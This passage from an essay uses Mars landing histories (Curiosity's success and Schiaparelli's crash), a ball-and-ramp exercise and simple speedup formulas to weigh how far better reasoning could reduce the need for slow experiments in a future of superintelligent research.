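Engineers can't yet build a molecular factory, but they do build spacecraft that have to work the first time. On 5 August 2012 NASA landed Curiosity, a rover of about 900 kilograms, on Mars using the sky crane, a system that lowered it on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Nobody had landed anything this way before. On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) tried to land Schiaparelli, a 577-kilogram module meant to prove the technology for a later rover, and it crashed.

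Neither agency could rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times as strong and surface air is about 60 times as dense. A parachute test at high altitude can match the thin Martian air but not the weaker gravity. Controllers couldn't step in during the landing either, because radio signals took longer to reach Earth than the six or seven minutes the descent lasted. *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program* (Mitcheltree, Steltzner and colleagues) discussed this problem before Curiosity flew. *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) recommends designing a lander and its tests together.

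### How Curiosity landed on the first attempt

According to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, a team planning to bring samples back from Mars feared at first that the sky crane's two bodies, joined by cables, would swing chaotically. Miguel San Martin, Curiosity's chief engineer for guidance and control, had learned from earlier rovers that he could steer such a pendulum. The team also consulted a helicopter pilot.

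Engineers could test many of the parts separately. They tried out the landing radar in the field, for example, and built a detailed model of it from the measurements. To predict how the parts would behave together, they used a simulation. Way (2013), in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, explains how it worked:

1. Engineers modelled 14 separate bodies, including the rover, the parachute and the rocket platform, and connected them to the flight software.
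2. They listed 682 inputs they were unsure of, such as the state of the atmosphere.
3. They simulated thousands of landings, choosing random values for those inputs each time.
4. They checked how close the simulated landings came to the limits of the design.

Way then compared the real landing with 8,001 simulated ones:

| Quantity | Simulation | Real landing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 24% of landings were closer | 2.4 km | 12.5 km |
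| Peak deceleration on entry | slightly higher on average | 12.6 g | 15 g |
| Fastest rotation under the parachute | 53° per second on average | 69° per second | 120° per second |
| Speed at touchdown | 0.75 m/s intended | about 0.65 m/s | 0.85 m/s |

There were still some surprises. High in the atmosphere, drag was about 20% stronger than expected, and the spacecraft slowed down sooner than in any of the simulated landings. Way couldn't tell whether the air was denser than expected or the drag coefficient was higher. The extra drag didn't affect the landing, because the guidance system kept measuring the spacecraft's motion and correcting its course. Later, the spacecraft slowed too little and lost an extra 340 metres of height before its parachute opened. NASA had chosen a low-lying site, so the spacecraft had plenty of height to spare. It also had plenty of fuel, and The Space Review reports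 that 140 of the original 400 kilograms were left after landing.

The most dangerous surprise was an error in the assumed strength of gravity. While the rover hung from its cables, the radar could use only two of its six beams, because the others might have detected the rover instead of the ground. The computer therefore had to work out the vertical speed partly from the assumed gravity, which was slightly too high for the landing site, so the rover touched down about 0.1 metres per second slower than intended. An equal error in the other direction would have brought it down at or above the limit of 0.85 metres per second, putting a heavy load on its wheels and suspension.

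Curiosity's success therefore owed something to luck. A better reasoner could have made that luck unnecessary, because a more detailed map of Martian gravity was already available. When engineers put that map into the simulation after the landing, the slowest simulated touchdowns became 0.08 metres per second slower, which showed how sensitive the system was. This illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's point about answers hidden in old data.

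By then NASA had also landed on Mars six times and had used the same simulation program on three earlier missions. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* reports that NASA used the program again in 2021, when it landed a second, slightly heavier rover with the sky crane. Among the earliest attempts, one Soviet lander crashed in 1971 and another stopped transmitting that year within two minutes of landing. The first American lander, Viking 1, succeeded in 1976, but only after its orbiter had photographed the planned site and NASA had chosen a smoother one.

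### Why Schiaparelli crashed

Most of Schiaparelli's descent went well. The trouble began when the parachute opened, 12 kilometres up, at a speed that ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* gives as 1,730 kilometres per hour. West East Space reproduces the inquiry board's account of what followed:

1. The module swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and for a moment it turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure.
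2. The sensor raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the module was turning steadily in one direction at the sensor's maximum rate. Its estimate of the module's orientation was soon wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.
3. The radar switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. But the software used the wrong orientation to convert this distance into a height, and concluded that the module was below the ground.
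4. The radar and the rotation sensor now disagreed. After five seconds, the software accepted the radar reading anyway, because it could not land without the radar.
5. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of 30. The module then fell from a height of about 3.7 kilometres.

The height came out negative because the software multiplied the radar distance by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical. For a beam pointing straight down, the cosine should be 1. With an error of 165 degrees it is −0.97, so a true height of 4 kilometres becomes 3.9 kilometres below ground.

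The size of the error depended on how long the warning flag stayed up. Engineers believed it would stay up for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had checked this when they accepted the sensor from its supplier. If the sensor's maximum rate were 165 degrees per second, a 15-millisecond flag would add an error of only about 2.5 degrees, while a one-second flag would add 165. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the module would probably have landed safely with a shorter setting. A laboratory bench test could have revealed the problem.

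Predicting the swinging was harder, because an opening parachute is difficult to model. But NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had studied this kind of motion closely for Curiosity, and the Schiaparelli team's simulations included no worst cases. The simulated swinging never came near the sensor's limit, so the team didn't plan for exceeding it.

When investigators fed the faulty sensor data into a computer simulation, it reproduced the software's mistakes. Someone could have simulated an out-of-range sensor before launch without knowing exactly how the parachute would behave, and a much better reasoner probably would have. So this crash is weak evidence that first attempts need full rehearsals, but it shows that a team can have a working simulation and still leave out the case that matters.

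Simple checks might also have saved the module. A lander can't be underground before it lands, and it can't hang upside down beneath a parachute. Software that rejected readings implying either could have switched to a backup method, such as a timer or its other measurements, without identifying the fault. Like the safety margin on Castle Bravo's yield, such checks protect against failures whose causes nobody has thought of.

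ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) quotes the agency's director general, Jan Woerner, as saying that without the sensor problem, ESA probably wouldn't have found the other weak spots. The inquiry also found that Schiaparelli had spun in an unexpected way, though David reports that the spin had no apparent link to the crash. A successful first use can hide faults that would ruin the second. Curiosity's gravity error, for example, might have ruined a later landing if engineers had not studied the data afterwards.

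### A ball, a ramp and one attempt

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023), a story based on several real workshops, describes a tabletop version of the Mars engineers' problem. Participants have to place a cup on the floor so that a metal ball rolling down a toy-car ramp will land in it. They may measure anything and test parts of the run, such as rolling the ball down the ramp and stopping it at the bottom, but they get only one complete run.

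In the story, Alison works out from the ball's starting height that it will leave the ramp at 3.4 metres per second and land 0.8 metres away. She then remembers that the ball spins. If a solid ball rolls without slipping, two-sevenths of its energy of motion goes into spin. This would lower the speed to about 2.9 metres per second and bring the landing point about 12 centimetres closer, which is more than the width of most cups. She corrects for the spin and still misses. She had noticed that the ramp bent when someone poked it, but had ignored the bending because its effect was too hard to calculate.

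Robert films the ball rolling down the ramp and uses the video to measure its speed at the bottom. He no longer needs to know how the ramp bends or how much the ball spins, because the measured speed already includes both effects. He also checks that a falling ball follows the standard equations. His ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

In the comments, johnswentworth puts the real success rate at 5–15% and attributes about half of those successes to luck. One group forgot a factor of two and happened to get the right answer. Only about four groups measured the speed from video, and about half of them succeeded. One that failed had averaged its measured speed with a less accurate calculated one.

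Readers disagreed about what this implies for a superintelligence. One took it as a sign that an AI could not get nanotechnology right on the first attempt. Another replied that a superintelligence would be at least as clever as Robert and would choose designs that avoided the messy parts. A third pointed out that Robert had relied heavily on measurements. Following the third reader, I think Robert's method depends mainly on being able to measure the difficult part separately, under the same conditions as the final run. Engineers could do this with Curiosity's radar, but not with a parachute opening above Mars.

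### Six ways to save tests

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare space probes with ordinary software. Software engineers test constantly because a failed test does little harm. Builders of space probes can't, so they think for longer before launch and add instruments to help answer questions that may come up later. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that people can replace many tests with thought when they have to, and they list several ways a superintelligence could go further.

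A superintelligence could re-examine old data, as Curiosity's engineers might have done with the gravity map. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Both methods take almost no laboratory time, but they can recover only what the old data or the simulation contains.

It could also find faster tests. Suppose an electronic part has to last ten years at 25°C and ages twice as fast with every 10°C rise. At 85°C it would age 64 times as fast, so an engineer could test ten years of use in about 57 days. This works only if the part fails in the same way at both temperatures. If a plastic seal melts at 80°C, the engineer can't use the test to predict how long the part would last at 25°C.

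Quick, unreliable tests can replace a slow, reliable one if there are enough of them. If each gives the right answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. But repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. Testing TGN1412 on a thousand more monkeys would not have revealed the danger, because the relevant cells in monkeys lack the drug's target.

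One test can sometimes check many possibilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Someone could number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing a little of every sample that has a 1 in that position. Testing the ten mixtures in parallel identifies the contaminated sample, because each result gives one digit of its number. This replaces 1,000 tests with ten, but the simple version fails if two samples are contaminated or if the samples react with each other.

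New instruments can save even more time. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest designing a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget after better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. That project had an advantage because sequencing DNA consists of many similar tasks that people can do in parallel. The radio-controlled bacterium would itself be a new kind of device, and developing it would probably take many tests.

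Finally, a superintelligence could skip a test by building something that works whichever of its best guesses is true. Safety margins do this for a range of values, but they add weight and cost. An ESA study that used data from earlier flights found that the heat shields for the ExoMars mission could be 30% lighter, even with some margin left in. Measurements therefore let engineers remove margins they had added because of uncertainty. A lander could use the saved mass to carry scientific instruments. A design that covers several guesses also fails if none of them is true, unless it has more general protection, such as the checks that Schiaparelli lacked.

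### What better guesses can save

Luuk's model, introduced at the start, puts a number on another saving, which comes from choosing better hypotheses to test. If b₁ and b₂ are the chances that a strong and a weaker agent pick the best available hypothesis, and r is the productive fraction, the strong agent's advantage is

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

For b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, this gives:

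| Productive hypotheses (r) | Strong agent's success per test | Weaker agent's success per test | Advantage (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Close to 0% | 90% | 10% | 9 |

In Luuk's simulations, the strong agent's advantage over the weaker one ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. But a large advantage doesn't mean fast progress. When Luuk filled three-quarters of the pool with useless hypotheses, the advantage rose from 1.8 to 7.5, mainly because the weaker agent wasted more tests. The strong agent went from 12 steps to 13. If each step were a month-long test, the strong agent would still need 13 months, and the weaker one would need about eight years.

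The model assumes each test takes a fixed amount of time, so its ceiling of nine doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is mostly about redesigning tests. Suppose the strong agent has an advantage of 4.8 from better guesses, makes each test half as long, and runs three equally useful tests at once. Its total advantage would be 4.8 × 2 × 3, or about 29. Running tests at the same time helps less when the choice of one test depends on the result of another, as it often does in research.

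Luuk disputes the idea that reasoning could replace tests altogether, noting that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but confirmed it only in 2012. The example shows that physicists needed a measurement, but not that confirmation had to take 48 years. Much of the delay came from designing, funding and building accelerators, which a superintelligence with enough resources might have done sooner.

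Luuk also argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, detailed observations of the planets, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Only the last two are measurements. People developed the notation and the calculus largely by thinking, so a mind that could do centuries of mathematics in a week would lack much less than Archimedes did.

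### How far experiments would slow a fast thinker

Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip leads to a general formula. Suppose waiting for tests takes up a share w of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes s times as fast and tests become t times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − w)/s + w/t]

If tests take a third of the time, as they do in the shopping trip, and thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, the results are:

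| Speed of tests | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 29 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 250 times as fast |

If the tests stay the same, even infinitely fast thinking could give at most a threefold speedup. Most of the disagreement is therefore about t and how many tests a better thinker could skip.

Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He names five possible limits on those returns: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, though not the laws of physics. For example, it could be used to design cell experiments that replace animal experiments. His estimate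 of a tenfold speedup in biology would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a similar prediction for technology as a whole. It estimates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take roughly 1,000 times as much research effort, and then allows another factor of ten for the drag from experiments and equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers. That comes to about ten million times in a decade, or 1,000 times more than it says is needed. (The paper elsewhere gives the low estimate as ten billion, which doesn't match its own growth rate.)

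The factor of ten is an important assumption. In the formula above, once thinking takes almost no time, more of it can't make up for slow tests. The paper's argument therefore depends on thinking also making experiments better, and the paper gives some good reasons to expect this. Researchers with so much AI labour could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing and analysing the most important experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and reuse old data. If tests originally take a third of the total time and thinking becomes nearly instant, making tests about 3.4 times as fast is enough for a tenfold speed-up.

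The paper also argues that rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth of overall progress, even with none in medicine or high-energy physics. That may be true of technology as a whole, but it is little help to someone who needs a particular drug or a measurement at a new energy. The fields that could stall in this scenario include some of those where researchers most need to explore untested regimes.

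### Delays that nature sets and delays that people can cut

How fast tests could become depends on why they are slow. These are some common causes:

| Delay | Typical length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Earth and Mars to line up | about 26 months between launch opportunities | Launching several landers at each opportunity |
| Flying to Mars | 245 days for Curiosity | A more powerful rocket, up to a point |
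| Building a large accelerator | a decade or more | Money, better designs and robot labour |
| Growing bacteria | about 20 minutes per doubling at best for *E. coli* | Starting with more cells |
| Human pregnancy | nine months | No known method |
| Human ageing | decades | Measurements that predict later health |

More money can't make launch opportunities to Mars more frequent, but it can increase how much people learn from each one. ESA flew one Schiaparelli lander. With a much larger budget, it could have sent ten landers with different parachutes and software, and learned within the same seven months which of them worked. An agency that needs five rounds of tests, each based on the results of the last, would still have to wait for five launch opportunities or find a way to test some of the designs on or near Earth.

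Starting with more cells can also shorten the time needed to grow a bacterial population. If *E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes, a single cell takes about ten hours to become a billion cells, while a million cells growing at the same rate take about three hours and 20 minutes. This doesn't help a researcher who needs to see how bacteria change over 1,000 generations, because the generations have to follow one another, which would take about two weeks at that rate.

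The delay caused by ageing is the hardest of these to avoid. Researchers can test a treatment on mice, which live for two or three years, but mice may respond differently from people. They can also look for a marker, such as a pattern in the blood, that predicts how long someone will live. Stored blood samples from people who have since died could help a superintelligence find such a marker without waiting.

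However, a treatment might improve the marker without improving health. In 1989 American researchers stopped giving patients two heart drugs in a large trial. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors had used as a warning sign, but patients taking them died more often than those on a placebo. A superintelligence that understood the body well enough might predict which treatments would have this problem. Checking its prediction for a new anti-ageing treatment would still require many years of following some of the people who took it.
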